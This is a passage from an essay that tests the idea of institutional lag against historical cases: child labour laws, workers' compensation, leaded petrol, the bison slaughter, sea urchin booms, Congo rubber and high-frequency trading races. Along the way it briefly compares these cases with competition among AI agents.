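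The manufacturer and reformer Robert Owen drafted a stronger bill in 1815. It would have banned children under ten from textile mills, limited older ones to ten and a half hours a day, and paid inspectors to check. Parliament spent four years on hearings. Edward Holme, a Manchester physician who gave evidence for the mill owners, would not say that standing for twenty-three hours a day must harm a child. The Act of 1819 applied only to cotton mills. It banned children under nine and allowed those under sixteen to work twelve hours a day.

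Parliament had also removed the paid inspectors. The law was enforced only if somebody complained to a magistrate, and a worker who complained could lose his job. In the cotton districts the magistrate might well be a mill owner or a friend of one. In 1825 the MP John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons that there had been only two prosecutions in six years. An owner who broke the law therefore ran almost no risk, however large the fine. Karl Marx later wrote that Parliament had been "shrewd enough not to vote a penny" for carrying out its early labour laws.

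In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land agent, published a letter on "Yorkshire Slavery" that compared mill children with the slaves whom British abolitionists were trying to free. The letter helped start a mass campaign. The Factory Act of 1833 covered most textile mills and limited children aged nine to twelve to nine hours of work a day, and those aged thirteen to seventeen to twelve hours. It also provided for four inspectors, each paid £1,000 a year, who could enter any mill and prosecute its owner.

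Four inspectors and a few assistants could not watch several thousand mills. They also struggled to prove a child's age, because England had no civil registration of births until 1837 and surgeons had to judge by height and teeth. Still, official returns show that the number of children under thirteen in textile mills fell by about half between 1835 and 1838. Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that better machines and rising incomes were already reducing the demand for child labour, and that the 1833 Factory Act only hastened the decline. Some of the recorded fall may also not have been real, because parents and owners learned to add a year or two to a child's age.

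The economist Howard Marvel (1977) gave a less flattering account of the 1833 Act in *Factory Regulation*. Water-powered mills stopped in dry weather and made up the time with long days afterwards. Limits on hours hurt them more than the big steam mills in the towns, so some large manufacturers stood to gain from the law. If Marvel is right, the Act passed partly because mill owners had conflicting interests.

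Even a well-enforced Factory Act missed most working children, because they worked on farms, in small workshops or in services, where no inspector went. In *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), the economic historian Jane Humphries used more than 600 autobiographies by working men to find out when and why they had started work. Boys who grew up in the early nineteenth century typically started at about ten, younger than earlier generations had, and starting ages rose again only later in the century. Many had lost their fathers to death, desertion or the army, or had fathers who could not earn enough for a large family. The autobiographers were not a random sample, and few women left such accounts. Still, the book suggests that poverty at home sent children to work while factories increased the demand for them, so child labour is hard to explain only by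 a few new machines that the law was slow to regulate.

Vickers and Ziebarth credit Parliament with responding flexibly when property rights needed reorganising, and call this an important cause of Britain's growth. It passed thousands of private acts to enclose land and build canals and turnpike roads. Its members also knew by 1815 what an effective factory law would contain, because Owen had given them one. Opposition was the main cause of the eighteen-year delay until 1833. Administration was also an obstacle, since the state had little experience of inspecting private businesses and no reliable record of anyone's age. Developing both would have taken years even if every mill owner had been in favour.

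### Accidents at work in America

William Ogburn, the sociologist who coined the term "cultural lag", chose American workplace accidents as his most careful test of the idea. He argued that before factories, people worked with simple tools and seldom suffered serious injuries, and the law of negligence dealt with those injuries well enough. If a bull got loose and gored a man, a court determined who had been careless and made the careless person pay.

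Machines injured more workers, but an injured worker still had to prove that his employer was at fault. The employer could then argue that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or that a fellow worker had caused it. Nicholas Farwell, a railway engineer in Massachusetts, lost a hand when another employee set a switch wrongly. In 1842 the state's highest court held that the railway owed him nothing because a fellow worker had caused the accident.

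Ogburn had no accident statistics for the early years, so he estimated the number of deaths and injuries. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the 1913 death rate for such jobs, about one per 1,000 a year, that would have meant 3,500 deaths in 1870. Later figures showed about 30 long disabilities and 100 shorter ones for every death, so he added roughly 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 shorter ones. He concluded that the country had needed a better system by some date between 1850 and 1870.

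The better system was workers' compensation. Employers pay a fixed scale of benefits for every injury at work, whoever was at fault. Most of the industrial states had it by about 1915, so Ogburn put the lag at roughly half a century. On his assumptions, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910.

Few injured workers or their families received much compensation. In a study of 902 temporary injuries in New York, 397 workers got nothing, and 304 got less than half of what the accident had cost them. An Ohio commission found that payment took over a year on average. Lawyers' fees and court costs took between 10% and 50% of the awards.

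The starting date of 1870 is the weak point, because Ogburn applied a death rate from 1913 to that year and admitted that nobody knew whether the rate had been the same. According to Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, coal mining became about 20% more deadly between the 1890s and the 1900s, while railways and metal mines seem to have become safer. Accidents probably increased mainly because many more people took dangerous jobs. Even half of Ogburn's estimate for 1870 would be well over a thousand deaths a year, with no system to support most of the families.

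The bigger difficulty with calling this a lag is that the law changed quite promptly, but in the employers' favour. Judges developed the employers' three defences around 1840, just as railways and factories were spreading. The court in Farwell's case reasoned that dangerous work already paid higher wages to cover the risk. Henry Seager, an American economist, questioned this in *Social Insurance* (1910). He wrote that the reasoning assumed workers would shun dangerous jobs unless the pay made up for the risk, and would then use the extra money to insure themselves. Fishback and Kantor found that workers of the time could not buy as much accident insurance as they wanted.

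Ogburn himself pointed out that ignorance does not explain the delay either. Germany had a compensation system by 1884, and most of western Europe followed before any American state had a lasting general law.

Workers' compensation laws then spread quickly, from five states at the start of 1912 to 42 of the 48 ten years later. Fishback and Kantor explain this by what each group expected to gain. Between 1885 and 1910 trade unions had concentrated on weakening employers' legal defences. For workplace accidents outside the railways, the number of states limiting those defences rose from seven in 1900 to 23 in 1911, and the number of state supreme court cases rose from 154 to 490. Over the same years, inflation-adjusted premiums for accident and liability insurance rose to three and a half times their earlier level, partly because employers bought more cover.

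Washington state shows how employers changed their minds. In 1902 its supreme court ruled that an employer who broke a safety law could not claim that the worker had accepted the danger. Employers persuaded the legislature to require only "reasonable" safeguards instead of "proper" ones, but in 1905 the court decided that "reasonable" meant whatever was necessary to prevent accidents. The number of such cases before the court rose from six in 1904 to 35 in 1905. The insurance rate for a new model factory with every safety device rose from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of wages.

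By then many employers preferred a predictable bill to the risk of a large verdict, even if the average payment was higher. They could also recover some of the cost through lower wages, which Fishback and Kantor found fully offset the higher benefits among non-union coal miners. Insurers expected to sell more policies. The American Federation of Labor, the main union body, switched to supporting compensation in 1909 after seeing how much of the money went to lawyers and insurers. The National Association of Manufacturers followed in 1911.

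Employers and workers could not have secured these terms through private contracts. Courts refused to enforce agreements in which a worker gave up the right to sue before an accident, because he might sell that right for too little. This protection was sensible, but it meant that only legislators could put these terms in place.

Courts also caused some purely procedural delay. Judges struck down early compensation laws in Maryland and Montana, and on 24 March 1911 New York's highest court struck down a compulsory one as an unconstitutional taking of employers' property. The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 garment workers. New York had to amend its constitution before it could pass a new compulsory law in 1913.

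That delayed New York by about three years, while Ogburn's lag was about fifty. Even at one session every two years, most state legislatures met about twenty times between 1870 and 1910. They then passed most of the compensation laws within about five sessions, under much the same procedures. The slowness of legislatures can therefore explain only a small part of the delay. By the time the laws passed, employers had come to expect to gain from them.

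The groups still disagreed about how much compensation to pay. *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* reports that employers in dangerous industries kept benefits down, while unions and the commissions that ran the system pushed them up. It is uncertain how many lives earlier laws would have saved. Ogburn thought employers would prevent accidents once they had to pay for them, and in a group of iron and steel plants the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. But Fishback found in a 1987 study that fatal accidents in coal mines rose after states introduced compensation. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where managers could not easily supervise them, and better insurance may have made some of them less careful.

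### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of the compound tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power and damages the engine. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and a scientist at the US Public Health Service had warned in October 1922 that the new fuel could endanger the public.

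In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after making tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. Some had violent delusions before they died. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol within weeks. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, jointly owned by General Motors and Standard Oil, suspended sales in May 1925. That month the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, held a public conference and appointed a committee of experts.

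The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, as long as there were rules for safe handling. It added that a longer study might find harm as more people used the fuel, and asked the government to pay for one. The government never funded the study, and sales resumed that year.

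Officials reached a decision about fifteen months after the deaths, so institutions had not been slow up to this point. Their mistake was to decide so quickly about lead, which does some of its damage over many years. The study could detect severe poisoning in adults, but it could not have shown whether small doses in childhood affect the brain.

For the next forty years, much of the research on lead came from a laboratory in Cincinnati funded by the lead and car industries. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He argued that everyone naturally had some lead in the body and that it did no harm below a certain level. He expected anyone who disagreed to prove it, but the industry funded most of the studies that might have provided the proof. The geochemist Clair Patterson broke this near-monopoly in 1965. He had measured lead in meteorites to work out the age of the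 earth, and he calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

Producers could have used alcohol instead of lead to prevent engine knocking, and General Motors' own researchers had tested it. But it took far more alcohol than lead, and nobody could patent alcohol. By the mid-1930s, about 90% of American petrol contained lead.

The United States began phasing out leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had chosen as the way to make the sharp cuts in other pollutants required by the Clean Air Act of 1970. General Motors had by then sold its share of Ethyl and now wanted unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. Ethyl sued and lost by one vote in the appeal court in 1976. Americans' average blood lead level fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980 as sales of leaded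 petrol declined. The agency cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% in 1985 and 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

Japan had eliminated leaded petrol by the late 1980s, and Britain ended general sales at the start of 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland et al., 2022) estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. The figure depends on the assumed effect of a given amount of lead on IQ. No later rule could reverse that loss, so leaded petrol is the clearest of the three cases of harm that outlasted its cause.

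Accounts of leaded petrol usually focus on producers defending their product. People suspected the harm before the first sale and an alternative existed, so neither ignorance nor a lack of remedies can explain most of the delay in banning it. In 2010 a British subsidiary of Innospec, one of the last makers of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Indonesia's legislators would still have faced that obstacle if they had acted faster.

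### Conflicts of interest

In all three cases, effective rules came soon after some powerful businesses changed sides or began to see an advantage in the rules.

| Case | Early warning | Remedy on offer | Effective rule | Businesses with a reason to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in British textile mills | 1784 | 1815 | 1833 | Large steam mills, if Marvel is right |
| American workplace accidents | 1850 to 1870, by Ogburn's estimate | 1884, in Germany | 1911 to 1920 in most states | Employers facing lawsuits and higher premiums |
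| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1922 | 1920s | 1973 to 1996 | Carmakers that needed unleaded petrol |

DuPont's support for limits on CFCs before the ozone treaty fits the same pattern. The pattern is consistent with *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology benefits most people only if it creates useful work for them and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Early British factory workers could not vote, and until 1824 the law banned their unions. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that conditions improved because workers organised and won political rights, and because later technologies such as railways created many new jobs.

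On this view, the word "lag" is misleading. It implies that the law will eventually catch up, when some people are working hard to prevent that. It also implies that everyone would benefit from the change, but the owners of cotton mills in 1819 did not think so, and they may have been right about their own profits.

The objection fits the Factory Acts and leaded petrol very well, but wages less well. In Allen's figures, real wages began to keep up with output around 1840. Most working men could not vote until 1884, and unions did not gain secure legal status until the 1870s. Political power may have helped to keep wages rising, but it came too late to explain how the rise began. Allen's account of capital fits the timing better, as does Acemoglu and Johnson's point about railways.

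Defenders of the argument from speed can accept most of this and reply that delay and self-interest reinforce each other. Suppose a harmful practice makes a profit of $1 million in its first year, and that profit grows by 30% a year. If legislators vote on a ban after two years, the owners have earned $2.3 million that they could use to fight it. If the vote comes after ten years, they have earned about $42.6 million, more than eighteen times as much for a wait five times as long. They would not spend it all on lobbying, but they could spend more than before, and they would lose larger profits if the ban passed.

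Other people also come to depend on the practice. Once leaded petrol was on sale everywhere, carmakers built engines that needed it. A sudden ban in 1960 would have affected millions of drivers, whereas one in 1925 would have inconvenienced only the owners of a few pumps and plants. Mill owners had more money at stake with each factory they built. When inspectors tried to make them fence off dangerous machinery in the 1850s, the owners formed an association to fight prosecutions, and in 1856 Parliament relaxed the rule.

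Delay can also strengthen the people who are harmed. American unions grew from 868,000 members in 1900 to 2.14 million in 1910, and they helped make the old accident law so expensive that employers gave it up. Injured workers knew that they were injured, knew who employed them and could join a union, so delay gave them time to organise. Children who breathed lead from car exhausts had no way of knowing how it had harmed them, and for most of fifty years delay helped the sellers of leaded petrol.

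The three cases give only limited support to the idea that slow procedure causes lasting harm. That idea fits the years Britain needed to build up an inspectorate and register births, and the three-year delay caused by New York's constitution. Leaded petrol mostly supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, and so does Parliament's removal of paid inspectors from Owen's bill. American accident law is the best evidence that delay and vested interests combine to cause harm, because employers had little reason to give up a cheap system until decades of lawsuits and union pressure made it expensive.

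## Markets that grew faster than restraint: bison, sea urchins and Congo rubber

Lawmakers had decades to regulate factories, workplace accidents and leaded petrol, so slow procedure explains little of that harm. They have much less time when demand from a distant market suddenly rises for something that people can simply take. Hunters killed nearly all the bison on the American plains in little more than ten years. Divers emptied sea urchin beds on several coasts even faster. In the Congo, exports of rubber grew about sixtyfold in eleven years because armed men forced villagers to collect it.

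### The hide boom

The Great Plains had 10 to 15 million bison around 1865. Settlers had taken more than a century to remove the herds east of the Mississippi, and most observers expected a similarly slow decline on the plains. *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011) argues that a new tanning method made the decline faster. American tanners had been unable to soften bison hides, but in 1870 or 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to do it. The leather was tough enough for boot soles and for the belts that drove factory machines. An English firm ordered 500 hides as an experiment, and much larger orders soon followed.

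Until then, hunters on the southern plains could sell little except meat, which spoiled in warm weather. Now a hide brought a hunter almost $3 at any time of year. Taylor estimates that a crew of four that included a good marksman could take in about $4,500 a month. The same four men would have earned about $200 between them as labourers.

Taylor's model explains why so many people joined in and why they didn't stop sooner. A hunter goes on hunting as long as

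pαS ≥ w

where p is the price of a hide, α his skill, S the size of the herd and w what he could earn elsewhere. When p jumped, thousands of men with only moderate skill found hunting worthwhile. As S fell the weaker hunters gave up, but the best carried on until the herd was very small. If Americans had been the only buyers, the glut of hides would have lowered the price and sent hunters home earlier. But even in the peak year bison made up only 3% or 4% of world hide exports, so the price hardly moved. Hunters got about $2.80 a hide in 1871 and $2.40 in 1882, when the bison were nearly gone. Nobody watching the price could have seen that bison were running out.

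The bison herd could have supported some hunting. Taylor assumes that the plains could feed 15 million bison and that a small herd would grow by 20% a year. The herd would then grow by 0.2 × S × (1 − S/15) million a year, where S is its size in millions. Growth would peak at 750,000 a year with a herd of 7.5 million. Colonel Richard Dodge, an army officer, estimated that hunters killed just over three million bison on the southern plains from 1872 to 1874, which is more than a million a year from only part of the range.

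Taylor estimates that exports totaled about six million hides between 1871 and 1883, and that hunters killed almost nine million bison to supply them because they ruined or lost many of the hides. The southern herd was gone by 1879 and the northern one by about 1883. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the plains states.

These figures are estimates, since American customs officers recorded bison and cattle hides together and Taylor subtracted the likely number of cattle hides. Foreign records support him. The American share of raw hides imported by Britain and France rose about tenfold during the southern slaughter, from around 0.5%, and there was no such surge in Canada, where nobody is known to have used the new process. Taylor calls the case "largely circumstantial", but the timing fits it better than the usual alternatives. The Union Pacific railway, for example,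 had crossed bison country by 1867, several years before the slaughter. But the new leather does not explain everything. Native and Métis hunters in Canada, who supplied fur traders with dried meat among other things, had wiped out a smaller herd by 1879 without any hide boom.

### The bison bills

Congress noticed the threat to bison early. Richard McCormick, the delegate from Arizona, introduced a bill to protect bison on public land on 13 March 1871, at about the time of the tanning discovery. According to *The Extermination of the American Bison*, the naturalist William Hornaday's 1889 history, Congress had the bill printed and did nothing more.

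Greenburg Fort of Illinois tried again in 1874 with a bill that would have allowed only Native hunters to kill female bison on federal land. The House first read it on 5 January and a committee recommended it on 10 March, according to the website American Legal History. Both houses had passed it by 23 June, but President Grant left it unsigned until Congress had adjourned, so it did not become law. On Taylor's figures, about two thirds of the southern hides left the country after 1874.

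The four questions about blame for a delay have mixed answers for the bison. The change was fast, and people knew about it. In August 1872 the London *Times* warned that hunting at that rate would wipe out the herds within a few years. A remedy is harder to identify because nobody could have patrolled all of the plains, but Taylor suggests a tax on exported hides, which officials could have collected at a handful of ports. The government could also limit a hunt, since it capped the killing of fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands at 100,000 a year.

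But the 1874 bill took less than six months, so procedure was not the obstacle. Grant's Secretary of the Interior, Columbus Delano, had written that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because he expected it to make Native Americans depend on farming. Several generals agreed. Taylor finds it hard to tell whether the government failed to act out of policy or ignorance, since it was also busy with a financial panic and the aftermath of the Civil War. But ignorance is a poor explanation for the bill's failure, because Congress had already debated and passed it.

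The speed of the decline still made the refusal more damaging. The southern herd lasted only five years after Grant let the bill die. If the herds had declined over a century, as they had in the east, the bill's supporters could have reintroduced it under a dozen presidents.

### What the bison nations lost

Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2023), in *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, measured what happened to the Native nations that had lived mainly on bison. They began with height, which reflects how well people ate as children. The anthropologist Franz Boas and his team had measured about 15,000 Native Americans around the end of the nineteenth century, and Feir and colleagues could use nearly 9,000 of those records. They compared two changes:

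effect = (change in height in bison nations) − (change in height in other nations)

The change is measured between people born while there were still bison and people born after 1886. The cutoff is 1886 because hunters killed the last wild herds in 1883 and dried bison meat kept for about three years. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all Native Americans equally, such as a general decline in diet.

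Before the slaughter, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 cm taller than other Native Americans and among the tallest people in the world. Those born afterwards lost all or nearly all of this advantage. In the 1900 census, the share of children who had survived was about 16 percentage points lower among mothers from bison nations than among other Native mothers. Men from bison nations were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. From 1945 to 2019, income per person was about 25% lower on their reservations than on others, a gap of about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars.

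The height result is the most convincing because it compares each nation with its own past. It may understate the effect, since the children who died were probably shorter than those who lived to be measured. The figures for child deaths, work and income only compare different nations after the event, and the bison nations also differed in other ways. For example, they were more often nomadic, and many had fought the American army. Feir and colleagues adjusted the income comparison for wars, lost land, railways, soil quality and several federal policies, and the gap remained.

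They also suggest it lasted partly because Native Americans could not easily move to where there was work or borrow to start a ranch or business. For decades, leaving a reservation generally required an official's permission, and there were few banks nearby. Bison nations with better access to credit in 1870 later caught up more.

The bison recovered better than the livelihood that had depended on them. A few ranchers had caught some and bred them, and hundreds of thousands now live in North America, mostly as livestock.

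### Roving bandits

The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles in one place leaves his victims enough to produce something he can steal next year, while a roving bandit takes everything because he won't be back. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues applied this idea to fishing in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (2006), arguing that mobile fleets and buyers can empty a stretch of sea faster than regulators can respond.

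Suppose a rocky ledge holds sea urchins worth $100,000. If divers took only half of them, the rest would breed well enough to yield $10,000 worth every year. At an interest rate of 5%, those future catches are worth $200,000 today. A diver with sole rights to the ledge would make $250,000 by leaving half and $100,000 by clearing it. A diver who expects another crew to take the rest next week would make only $50,000 by leaving half, and so has reason to clear the ledge even if they are no greedier or more short-sighted than the first.

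The main market for urchins is Japan, where people eat the roe as sushi. As Japan's own catch declined, importers bought from one foreign coast after another. The dates and declines below are approximate.

| Coast | Boom began | Peak catch | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | after 1945 | 1969 | about half by the early 1990s |
| Northern California | 1985 | 1988 | down by over 80% within ten years |
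| Oregon | 1986 | 1990 | down by over 80% within ten years |
| Maine | 1987 | 1993 | down by over 90% by 2010 |

Chile is an exception. Its boom began in the 1970s, and it still lands more urchins than any other country.

Officials often did not want to protect urchins. In southern California, where the fishery began in the early 1970s, the state considered them a pest because they ate kelp, and it let divers take as many as they liked, according to Resilience's *In novel approach to fisheries, fishermen manage the catch* (2011). Maine's lobstermen also considered them a nuisance. Then, in the mid-1980s, Maine urchins became popular in Japanese sushi markets (Eilperin, *Fisheries being plundered, researchers say*, 2006). Sea cucumbers and elvers (young eels) went through similar booms and busts in Maine, according to the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to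 Local Fisheries*.

Maine stopped issuing new urchin licences in 1994, seven years after the boom began and one year after the peak. This was quick compared with most reforms. The state also gave divers and dealers a formal role in setting the rules, but the catch kept falling. One reason was that the state managed the coast as two large zones. Urchins live in small patches and hardly move, so a crew could clear one ledge and go on to the next without leaving its zone or breaking a rule.

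In Maine's lobster fishery, which shared the coast and often the harbours with the urchin fishery, the catch instead rose from about 20 million pounds a year in the 1980s to more than 120 million in 2012. The anthropologist James Acheson described in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988) how the fishermen of each harbour defended their own waters, if necessary by cutting the lines of an outsider's traps. They also notched the tails of egg-bearing females before throwing them back, so that others would do the same. State law backed some of these customs, and in 1995 it let fishermen in each of seven zones vote on trap limits. Warmer water and a shortage of cod, which eat young lobsters, also helped. But the customs were already generations old when the biggest catches came, whereas urchin divers had to invent rules during a rush.

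Berkes and his co-authors also concluded, according to the extracts in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), that restraining institutions "must be in place before the resource is at risk", because a small local stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem. They favoured giving local people rights over the resource. But people in one harbour can do little about demand from another continent, and *Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology* uses the roving bandits to argue for managing the sea at several levels at once.

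Of the three cases, Maine's urchins best fit the idea of institutional lag. The market grew within a few years, and limits on licences were an obvious remedy. No powerful group blocked these limits for decades, and the state adopted them just too late. Ignorance also contributed, because nobody had counted an animal thought to be worthless.

The loss may last because, once divers had removed the urchins, kelp grew back over the rocks and sheltered crabs that eat young urchins. Robert Steneck, a marine biologist and co-author of the roving-bandits paper, wrote with colleagues that kelp forests and urchin-grazed rock can each persist for decades or centuries. The damage is mainly to a fishery and the families who lived from it, since some people may prefer the kelp.

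### Rubber from the Congo

In 1885 the European powers recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory about 75 times the size of Belgium. Three years later John Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, patented an air-filled tyre for bicycles. Demand for rubber soared, first for bicycles and then for cars. Rubber trees planted in Asia would take years to yield, but wild rubber vines already grew in the Congo's forests. Whoever collected that rubber first could sell it at high prices until the plantations caught up.

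Leopold claimed all land that Africans were not visibly farming, along with everything that grew on it. In 1892 he granted large parts of the north to two companies, Abir and Anversoise. Their agents earned more when their posts delivered more rubber. Armed guards set quotas for each village and took women hostage until the men returned with enough. They flogged or killed people who fell short. Officers sometimes demanded a severed hand for each cartridge as proof that soldiers had not wasted ammunition. Rubber exports rose from about 100 tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901. Villagers under pressure cut down vines they could have tapped again, and then had to walk further for the next load.

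The powers had already promised in the Berlin Act of 1885 to protect the Congo's inhabitants and keep its trade free, but they appointed no one to enforce these promises. George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, published an open letter to Leopold in 1890 describing forced labour and killings, and missionaries sent home more reports during the 1890s.

Edmund Morel worked for the Liverpool shipping line that carried the Congo's trade. He noticed that ships returned full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mainly guns and ammunition, which suggested that nobody was paying for the rubber. He left his job in 1901 to campaign. In 1903 the House of Commons called for action, and the British consul Roger Casement travelled upriver to take evidence. His report appeared in early 1904, and Morel founded the Congo Reform Association that March. The missionary Alice Seeley Harris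 supplied photographs of mutilated villagers, which the campaign showed at public meetings. Leopold's own commission of inquiry confirmed most of the charges in 1905. Belgium annexed the Congo in November 1908, and the new administration phased out most of the forced rubber collection over the next four years.

Belgium annexed the Congo four and a half years after Morel's association was founded, which is fast for a moral movement. The campaign against the British slave trade took twenty years. But rubber exports had peaked three years before the association existed, and in the Abir territory the vines were running out by 1906. Asian plantations overtook wild rubber a few years later. The reformers therefore ended a system that was already becoming less profitable, and nobody knows how long it would have survived if the vines had lasted.

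The death toll is uncertain because there was no census until the 1920s. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), accepts estimates that the population fell by about half, or ten million, between 1880 and 1920. The Belgian demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson thinks the initial population was smaller and estimates a fall of one to five million. Both figures include people killed by soldiers, people who died from hunger and epidemics such as sleeping sickness, and children who were never born. Historians disagree about how many of the deaths from disease to blame on forced labour, which drove hungry people into the forest and spread infection around the country.

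Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero measured the long-term effects of the two concessions in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021). Leopold's officials drew the boundaries with little knowledge of the land, so villages just inside and just outside were probably much alike in 1892. Any sudden difference at the boundary today therefore probably comes from the concession. Lowes and Montero found that people inside have less schooling, less wealth and worse health. Village chiefs there provide fewer public services and are less likely to have been elected, which fits the companies' habit of ruling through chiefs who would deliver rubber. But people inside also trust one another more and are more willing to share income. The comparison probably understates the total harm, because the state also forced people outside the concessions to collect rubber.

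The rubber trade grew fast enough to count as a mismatch with the institutions that could have restrained it, and from the mid-1890s anyone in Brussels who wanted to know about the violence could have found out. Belgium also had a remedy, because it had lent Leopold money in 1890 in return for the right to annex the Congo ten years later. When the time came in 1901, the year exports peaked, the government let the matter drop at the king's wish. Slow procedure explains very little of the delay in annexation. Leopold wanted to keep the profits, and many Belgian politicians were content to leave him the responsibility.

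### What the booms had in common

Hide hunters and urchin buyers could leave when the resource was gone. The hunters moved from Kansas to Texas and then to Montana, and the buyers changed continents. Rubber companies were tied to their concessions, but their method spread. In 1899 France divided much of its own Congo colony among some forty companies on Leopold's model, with similar abuses. An authority that can act in only one place has little control over people who can make the same money elsewhere. Competition among AI agents could be an extreme case, since an agent can switch markets in seconds.

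The losses also outlasted the boom, though in different ways. The bison recovered as a species, while the people who had depended on them stayed poorer. Kelp has replaced the urchins. Rubber vines could regrow, but many people had died, and the concession villages are still worse off. In all three cases, a later rule could stop further damage but could not repair much of what had already happened. This is better evidence for the last clause of the fourth premise, that some harm lasts, than for the claim that slow institutions caused the harm. The argument also depends on a physical stock or human lives being at stake. If agents overcharge each other for digital services, a refund may be enough to repair the harm.

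Native Americans and Congolese villagers had almost no say in the institutions that might have protected them. Most Native Americans could not vote, and Congress did not make all of them citizens until 1924. Treaties of the 1860s had promised several plains nations exclusive hunting grounds, but the army did not keep hide hunters out. In two of the three cases, a rule was in force before the boom, but the people it protected could not make anyone apply it. Urchin divers could vote and lobby, but those who lost most were future divers, who had no reason yet to take part.

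### Booms that nobody remembers

These cases are well known because they ended badly, which makes them a poor guide to how often fast markets escape control. Suppose that 100 sudden booms occur and 20 end in disaster. If historians write about 75% of the disasters but only 5% of the other booms, readers will know of 15 disasters and 4 other booms, so disasters will make up 79% of the cases they know but only 20% of all cases.

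Restrained booms are not hard to find. Divers in British Columbia began selling geoducks, large burrowing clams, in 1976, and Asian buyers soon paid high prices for them. Canada limited the number of licences within a few years and gave each licence a fixed share of the catch in 1989. The fishery still operates, and few people outside the trade have heard of it. The quota on Pribilof seals worked on land, but ships began killing seals in the open sea, where it did not apply, and the herd shrank badly. In 1911 the United States, Britain, Russia and Japan agreed to ban the hunt at sea, and the seals recovered.

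A fairer test starts from a full list of cases instead of the famous ones. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello et al., 2008) used catch records for more than 11,000 fisheries from 1950 to 2003 and counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its highest level. By 2003 most had not collapsed. The 121 fisheries that guaranteed each fisherman a share of the catch were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest, though governments may have introduced shares mainly where fisheries were already well run.

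Results are worse for sea cucumber fisheries, which are the most like the urchin trade. Sean Anderson and colleagues reviewed them worldwide in *Serial exploitation of global sea cucumber fisheries* (2011). New fisheries grew five to six times faster in 1990 than in 1960, and they opened further and further from the main buyers in Asia. Overfishing had reduced stocks in 81% of the fisheries assessed, and 38% still had no regulation. Since the review was not limited to famous collapses, it is better evidence than the bison that sudden demand from far away often grows faster than local rules can adapt. But sea cucumbers are slow, valuable and easy to pick up, so the review is weaker evidence about fast markets in general.

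## Electronic trading: rules for competition faster than people

For about two decades, machines have competed on stock exchanges too fast for any person to follow. This makes electronic trading the closest precedent for competition among AI agents. Every order has to pass through the exchange's computers, so regulators can stop a bad trade before it happens by having a rule built into those computers. Nobody had this power over hide hunters or urchin divers.

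### The race for stale prices

An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell each stock. It matches the best price first and, among equal prices, the offer that arrived first. High-frequency trading firms use computers to send and cancel offers within tiny fractions of a second, and they usually hold what they buy only briefly. Many are market makers, which offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices.

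A market maker's offer goes stale when news changes what a share is worth. Suppose a firm is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00, and a jump in American prices makes them worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so only the firm whose message arrives first gains or saves £20. The market maker will lose this race nine times out of ten. It makes up the loss by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which costs other investors money.

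Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often such races happen. Ordinary exchange records show only the winner, because a failed attempt leaves the list of offers unchanged, so they obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the replies sent to firms that were too late. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

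The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about 200,000 millionths of a second to react to a flash of light. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

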